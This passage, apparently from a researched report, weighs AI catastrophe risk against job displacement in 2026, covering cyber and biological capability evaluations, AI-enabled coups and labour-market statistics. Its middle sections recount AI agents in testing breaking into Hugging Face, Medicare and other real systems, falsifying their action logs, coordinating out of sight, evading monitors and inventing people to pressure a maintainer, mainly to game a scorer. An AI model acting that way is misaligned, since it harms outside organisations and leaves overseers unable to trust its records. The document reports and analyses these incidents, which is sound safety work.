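The company ran a similar exercise with the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the specialists came out slightly ahead this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. In both exercises a handful of teams wrote plans, and the laboratory trial shows that much can go wrong when people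 carry out a plan.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but objects that the decision depends heavily on the opinions of a few experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. The chemists' ratings show why relying on so few experts is a problem. Of the three chemists, two thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero.

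### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

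AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. A second simulation provides better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before the later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not limited to one company's model.

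AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether their results reflect a new, faster trend. By then, its tests had become too easy to measure the best models well. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

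The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of its model Astra. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, which no OpenAI model had received before. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it did this with a browser and an operating system that had been strengthened against attack.

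OpenAI's actions suggest that this judgement about its own product was not just advertising. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned customers its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

The rating describes what Astra can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. Breaking into a computer doesn't usually kill anyone. To cause mass death, an attacker would have to disable an essential service, such as electricity or water, in many places at once and keep it down despite engineers' efforts to restore it. Neither AISI's simulations nor OpenAI's tests measured whether this was possible.

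### Whether defenders gain as much

People who protect computer networks can use the same models. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws, and OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities for defensive work. If a company finds and repairs a flaw before an attacker finds it, an equally good AI system won't help the attacker much in exploiting that flaw.

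The argument that defenders gain too depends on people installing the repairs. A software company might fix a flaw in a day while a hospital goes on using the old version for years. The delay is likely to be worse in biology, because however quickly an AI system designs a vaccine, it still has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. So the argument is fairly good for well-run computer networks but much weaker for pandemics.

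Developers also try to stop their models from helping attackers. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring on top of these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% isn't an attacker's chance of success. But safeguards on a company's servers can't protect a stolen copy of the model. Anthropic said in June that a capable, determined state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. The company did not think such states were making this a priority.

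### Seizing power without asking people to help

A president who orders troops to close parliament needs generals to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and officials to keep the government running afterwards. If enough of them refuse, he fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It points out that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power, and warns that with such AI a small group, or even one person, might not have to.

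They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A soldier swears an oath to the country and has a conscience, but an AI system might obey whoever controls it.
- Someone who helps to build a system could give it a secret loyalty. An army might test it, find nothing wrong and install it in its weapons, only for it to obey a different master on the day of the coup.
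- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves, and use its superhuman skill at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power until they were able to take over.

Plotters could use these advantages in different ways. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) covers military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power.

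The risk of AI helping people seize power depends on whether they still need other people's cooperation, and the unemployment rate is a poor guide to that. An army could keep every soldier on its payroll and still buy so many autonomous drones that the soldiers' refusal to obey no longer mattered. The US armed forces, including reserves, make up only a little over 1% of the country's workforce, so replacing all of them would barely change the jobs figures. If AI instead put most office workers out of a job but soldiers and police were still human, a would-be dictator would need their cooperation as much as ever. Mass unemployment might weaken citizens in other ways, for instance if the state no longer depended on their taxes, but a coup could happen without it.

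A law against replacing workers with machines would keep human soldiers in their jobs, but it wouldn't stop an army from adding drones or a private group from building a new force with no human soldiers.

### What could stop an AI-enabled coup

Nobody can run a trial of a coup, so there is no evidence on this risk comparable to the laboratory experiment or AISI's simulated networks. Davidson and colleagues are also writing about systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategic planning. Astra's rating suggests that AI is becoming very strong at hacking, but Anthropic's criticism of Mythos 5.1's strategic judgement suggests that progress in the other skills is uneven.

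A coup also takes physical force. Private plotters would have to buy or build many drones and robots, which takes money, factories and time and would be hard to hide. A general or head of state would face much less of an obstacle, because they already command an arsenal and could have ordinary military reasons for putting AI in charge of it. Davidson and colleagues think these people, along with the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, are the most likely to attempt a coup.

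Legislators, rival companies and loyal parts of the army could also use AI to uncover or resist a plot to seize power, as long as their systems were roughly as good as the plotters'. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

This advice partly conflicts with the usual protection against terrorists and criminals. When OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, criminals have more trouble getting them, but the group gains an advantage over everyone else. One compromise would be to give access to enough vetted outside organisations that they could watch one another, but not to the public.

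Courts and constitutions can also prevent a coup, but only if people refuse to carry out orders that judges rule illegal. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, and these systems might be more dependable than frightened conscripts. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal or make an exception for themselves.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules against such misuse and audits to look for secret loyalties. An auditor would be looking for something that a skilled person had carefully hidden, possibly in a system that could help hide it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. The test was artificial, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but the result suggests that a system could pass an audit and still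 have a secret loyalty.

People who used AI to seize power would risk losing that power to the AI. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the systems that seized power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems were misaligned, the plotters would have made it very easy for those systems to take power themselves. That might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and expose everyone else to the same loss of control.

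## Can the development of such systems cause harm before they reach the market?

An AI system can't affect employment until people use it for work. Before then, its developer trains it, tests it and often uses it inside the company. In 2026, several developers found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during these stages. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and no malicious user was involved.

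Developers know least about a system while they are training and testing it. They also switch off some safeguards during tests, because they learn little about whether a model could attack a simulated network if it refuses to try. They rely instead on a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from other systems, so that the model's actions have no effect outside it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

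Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to find out what went wrong. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a service meant for installing software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face.

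The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the same service, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that OpenAI did not know were impossible. They had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into the software, but after reading a published description of ExploitGym they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

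Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of it. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but might still lead to a solution. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then proceeded when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

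METR also found agents working on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained false entries, all minor. Developers use such records to catch misbehaviour.

The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data from Hugging Face. According to Paubox, a company blog, Hugging Face said it found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible.

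OpenAI never meant to release the research model that caused most of the damage, so it would not have entered the labour market.

METR's account has limits. It mostly covers a single week, and OpenAI could remove confidential material. The investigators used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to sift through the records. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about the wording, though they stand by their conclusions.

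### Earlier signs in training

The behaviour began two months earlier, in training, with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. It tried to break through the software service to reach the files, and failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a file about proteins left a note in the same service asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May, agents had used the service to get onto the internet.

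OpenAI later found that attempts to find hidden files and test the system's limits had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts earned a higher score, so training reinforced them. OpenAI compares the problem to the boat that drove in circles. It says it had invested heavily in finding and fixing such faults, but this one survived in one of its most capable models.

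OpenAI staff saw some of this as it happened. An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the service crashed on 4 July, the security team found that agents had taken control of it. The team repaired the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, the day before the agents began sending messages again. The managers handling the crash hadn't understood that agents were communicating with one another.

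LeCun is optimistic because he expects engineers to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Engineers at OpenAI had eight weeks of failures to learn from, but the people who noticed them and the people who could have stopped the tests didn't put the evidence together in time.

Signs also appeared outside the company. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki (Fortune, 2026). The agents had used its pages for about two months to share advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup.

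### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

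Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In four separate runs, it obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
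- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. That is reasonable for most of what happened, since the models were told to break in and were misinformed about where they were. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because correcting its mistake about the target didn't make it stop. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

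AISI found a similar problem on 28 July, while agents were attacking one of its simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

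Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Mythos 5 therefore wouldn't necessarily misbehave in a fifth of its runs elsewhere.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond what AISI had intended. But AISI points out that agents also went beyond this in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task. It can't yet say when, or how fully, the agents recognised that the people they were deceiving were real.

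### An agent asked about medical spending

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament to describe what an internal OpenAI agent did while researching medical spending on 19 June. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It could read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file there. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

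OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The company had identified the incident by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

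This break-in did the least damage of those described here, but it is the most relevant to ordinary work. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, even as an exercise. An employee given the same assignment would have used the published figures or requested access to the rest.

### How much the incidents prove

Before these incidents, the evidence for instrumental convergence came mostly from toy cases such as hide-and-seek. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. They did this for a test score, and no hostile person was directing them.

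There is much less evidence that such systems act to gain lasting power. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself out of the test environment or deliberately tried to escape. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). That is reassuring about motive, but a system can cause harm without ill will, as the machine in Altman's 2015 story does.

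The total harm was far below Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, and nobody is known to have died. The agents' access to OpenAI's research cluster may matter more than the data they took, because Karnofsky's scenario would have to begin on a developer's own computers. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried to use the cluster in this way, but a more capable system with the same access and a longer-term goal could be much harder to stop.

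In a test OpenAI designed after the incident, a model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, with the company's usual safeguards. The company also says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it made this comparison with hindsight, after studying exactly this behaviour. Still, both findings suggest that developers can prevent many such incidents if they use the same protections inside the company as they do for the public.

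Such behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. The spreadsheet and Medicare agents were doing other kinds of work, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from companies' public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in all, ranging from escaping a test environment to faking results. METR went looking for interesting cases, so its list does not show how often such behaviour occurs.

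Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 it examined. That is rare, but developers run agents so often that OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At Anthropic's rate, a billion runs would produce over 42,000 intrusions. This is not an estimate for OpenAI, whose models and tasks were different, but it shows why a low failure rate may still be too high.

The evidence weighs against the idea that the first disclosures were a stunt to show off the companies' products. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators raised this possibility, and companies do benefit from looking powerful. But Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, AISI, a government body, reported its own mistakes, and Australian officials confirmed the weakness in the Medicare portal.

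More cases emerged as companies searched their records. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a misconfigured security test (Nairametrics, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents*, 2026). In September, OpenAI revealed six more incidents and a framework for reporting them (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). By early October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The July attack was still the most severe that OpenAI had found, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, so the notifications don't represent 100 break-ins on that scale.

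OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last. The agents in July were easy to understand afterwards because they wrote down what they were doing, including their doubts. People would learn much less from an agent that successfully falsified its records.

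### How competition adds to the risk

A company that tests for longer pays for the delay, while most of the benefit may go to other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra month of testing would lower the chance of a serious incident by two percentage points, and that the incident would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $4.5 billion. The extra month is then worth $10 million to the company and $100 million to everyone, including the company. If the company expects to lose $40 million of business to a rival in that month, it will skip the testing.

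If the rival waited too, the company would lose little or no business, and the same month of testing would be worthwhile. Competition can therefore make companies take risks each would prefer to avoid. The pressure starts well before a product goes on sale, because a company that halts a training run in May has less to sell in September.

Companies can still pause development when they are alarmed enough. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and alignment work, which it says delayed its research at significant cost. *Path to Astra* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the large run started on 28 August.

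Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed a second pause, in September, to an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would halt other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The pause therefore covered all the stages at which a model can do harm before release, whereas the August pause had mainly concerned training. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

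Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. So competitive pressure doesn't always override safety concerns. But OpenAI took these steps after its own agents had misbehaved, and a company that hasn't yet had that experience has less reason to do the same.

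In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed addressing this problem by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators.

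Outside evaluators might have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let the test continue. But a company that waits while a rival carries on would still be at a disadvantage. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, but it can't coordinate the industry's pace alone.

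## Would mass job loss come before or after dangerous capabilities?

Karnofsky thinks the risk of catastrophe from AI may come before mass job loss, though people often treat job loss as the nearer problem. His reason is that AI would have to be very powerful and versatile before it could leave large numbers of people permanently without work.

### Karnofsky's argument about timing

If AI could drive every truck in the United States, more than 3 million drivers would need other work. Karnofsky expects they would find it, as displaced workers have through centuries of automation. US unemployment was around 5–6% when he wrote, much the same as fifty years earlier. AI would keep those drivers out of work for good only if it outperformed them at essentially every task anyone would pay them to do.

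Some of that work is hard to automate, such as looking after small children or repairing old houses. It could even become well paid, because automation elsewhere would make the economy richer and leave more money to spend on things only people could do. Karnofsky thinks AI might need human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills to make even a tenth of people unemployable.

AI could automate science by writing code, developing theories and designing experiments, without being able to change a nappy or calm a frightened patient. If it needed people to do the lab work, it would create some jobs. Karnofsky therefore sees a good chance that AI able to do the work of successful scientists and engineers will arrive before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable. AI with those scientific skills could also do AI research, so a dangerous feedback loop could begin while most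 people still had jobs.

He suspects that people who expect the opposite order assume the same tasks will be easy or hard for machines as for humans. An insurance underwriter usually has more formal training than a make-up artist, but underwriting is mostly text and numbers, so a chatbot could take it over sooner.

The argument depends on people being able to move to the jobs that remain. A 58-year-old truck driver may not be able to retrain as a nurse, or may live far from any hospital that is hiring. Karnofsky sets temporary unemployment aside because the economy has always destroyed and created jobs, but older workers can remain unemployed for a long time.

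Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has tried to measure how hard the move is. According to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), he used a US government survey of more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The survey doesn't record whether AI was the reason, so Mei scored each person on how exposed their occupation was to AI, how widely their industry had adopted it and whether their employer had abolished their position. He counted the 30% with the highest scores as probably displaced by AI.

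That group took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and was about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. For the years before 2023, Mei found no significant difference between the two groups. People aged 35 or over had more trouble than younger ones. So the move is harder than Karnofsky's truck example suggests, but most of these people still found work.

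### Harmless systems can displace workers too

An AI system needs much less capability than Karnofsky describes to displace people in a single occupation. Software that turns a doctor's notes into billing codes could put hospital staff out of work without being able to break into a network or design a virus.

A doctoral researcher at RAND, a research organisation, interviewed hospital leaders, medical coders and AI vendors about AI software for medical coding for *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026). The software does the simpler coding that beginners used to learn on, so hospitals may struggle to train new experts. It can also increase demand for the experts they already have. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs has found weak employment in several other occupations, including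 marketing, graphic design and customer service.

Narrow AI systems could in principle cause mass unemployment even if none of them was dangerous. If they took over hundreds of occupations within a few years, people might not be able to retrain quickly enough. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that technical efficiency was growing faster than the economy could find new uses for labour, and he called the result technological unemployment.

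But much of today's office automation comes from general-purpose models rather than narrow systems. A company can use the same model to answer customers' complaints and to look for security flaws in its software. Harmless systems could displace workers first, but developers are mostly building general ones, whose usefulness at work and capacity for harm tend to grow together.

### Why reliability affects the order

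An AI system that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview first did in AISI's simulated network attack, is of little use to most employers but could be very useful to a criminal. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%

An employer who gives a system ten invoices to process wants all ten done correctly. With the same 30% success rate, the chance of that is:

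0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 1 in 170,000

Suppose the attacker needs at least one success in ten tries, the employer needs all ten to succeed, and each wants a 90% chance of getting that. The attacker needs a system that succeeds about 21% of the time, and the employer needs one that succeeds about 99% of the time. If AI becomes reliable gradually, it could be good enough for the attacker years before it is good enough for the employer.

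*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Patwardhan and colleagues in which AI systems matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Newer models have probably improved on that. Even a success rate of one in two would be more than enough for the attacker in this example, but the employer would need a much higher one.

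The 97% figure rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attempts are independent, so failing once doesn't make the next failure more likely. If the system could instead always break into 30% of networks and never into the other 70%, ten attempts on the same network would have the same 30% chance of success as one. An attacker willing to rob any company could try ten different networks, but that wouldn't help one who wanted to shut down a particular power grid.

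The other assumption is that failed attempts don't alert the defender. If each failure had a 50% chance of getting the attacker permanently locked out, the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 97% to about 46%. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, so its results don't show how often failures would lead to a lockout.

Even if both assumptions held, AISI's ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate of 30%. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts could be anywhere from about 50% to almost 100%.

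Some catastrophes also require a long series of successes. If a plan to make a biological weapon has ten stages and the plotters have a 90% chance of passing each one, they have only about a 35% chance of finishing without a failure. They might be able to repeat a failed stage if nobody noticed the failure. An AI system trying to take power would have the same difficulty if its first visible mistake led people to shut it down. The reliability argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for a takeover.

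Employers can use unreliable systems when the work is easy to check. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and one hour to check, and AI writes a good one half the time. Without AI, ten reports take 100 hours. With AI, they take 60: ten hours to check them all and 50 to rewrite the five bad ones. An employer who didn't need any more reports could manage with 40% fewer staff.

Some displacement could begin well before AI is reliable enough to work alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners.

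### The American labour market at the end of 2026

The United States did not have mass unemployment at the end of 2026. Its unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%*. In the last week of November, 181,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefits, which Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) reports was the lowest number since 1969. The Thanksgiving holiday probably reduced that number somewhat, but claims had been falling throughout the year.

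Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people left the labour force. The unemployment rate counts only people who have a job or are looking for one, so it can fall because people stop looking. Lower immigration and the retirement of older workers also mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low.

Benefit claims mainly show how many people employers are laying off. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, so employers could stop hiring beginners without raising the number of claims much.

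Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 such announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The monthly figures were erratic, falling from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and then rising to 20,992 in November. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told Marketplace that the companies blaming AI were mostly in technology until Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate linked, or appeared to link, large cuts to it.

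These announcements are a poor measure of displacement. A company may never carry out the cuts, or may blame AI because that sounds better than blaming weak sales. But the count also leaves out companies that quietly stop replacing people who leave. For comparison, Infobae reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025.

AI has also created work. Goldman Sachs estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 more construction jobs since 2022 than growth in the wider industry would predict. Nobody has a complete count of the jobs AI has created or destroyed, so this estimate doesn't show a net gain.

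### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who studied records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with.

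Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. Comparing the two gives:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

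Employers were hiring fewer young workers into occupations exposed to AI, but young workers already in those occupations weren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them. Employment was steady or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

That pattern suggests that AI is partly responsible. The timing does too, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations.

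But exposed occupations also employ more graduates, and when the researchers accounted for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. The two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their results, adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers describe their findings as early signs rather than an estimate of what AI has caused.

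*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a wider measure of missing hires from two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The groups extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend predicted. This estimate depends on the old trend being a good guide to what would have happened without AI. White-collar employment had also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The groups say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also be to blame.

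### Longer searches for work

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI, especially among young people. He tracked people as they moved in and out of unemployment and found that workers in those occupations weren't leaving their jobs any faster but were taking longer to find new ones.

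Slow hiring can raise unemployment without any increase in layoffs. If a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate eventually settles at:

*s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

As a made-up example, suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 24% of the unemployed find one. Unemployment then settles at 4%. If only 19% find a job each month, it settles at 5%, and if only 9% do, it settles at 10%. So mass unemployment could develop while layoffs, and therefore new benefit claims, stayed low.

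AI doesn't explain all of the slowdown. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a Richmond Fed study, found that job-finding fell most among people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But workers in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of the total decline since mid-2023. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed attributed 2.9 percentage points of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to a shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' growing preference for AI-related roles and specialised skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*.

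The pattern is similar in Sweden. Social Europe's *Sweden's White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* describes a trade union study of 369 occupations between November 2022 and July 2026. The number of white-collar workers registered as unemployed rose by 47% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 10% in the second least exposed quarter. The union's researchers warn that an economic downturn began around the same time.

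### Studies that find no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, because they thought any effect of AI on employment should be easiest to see in this group. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, since unemployment always rises when new graduates start looking for work. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

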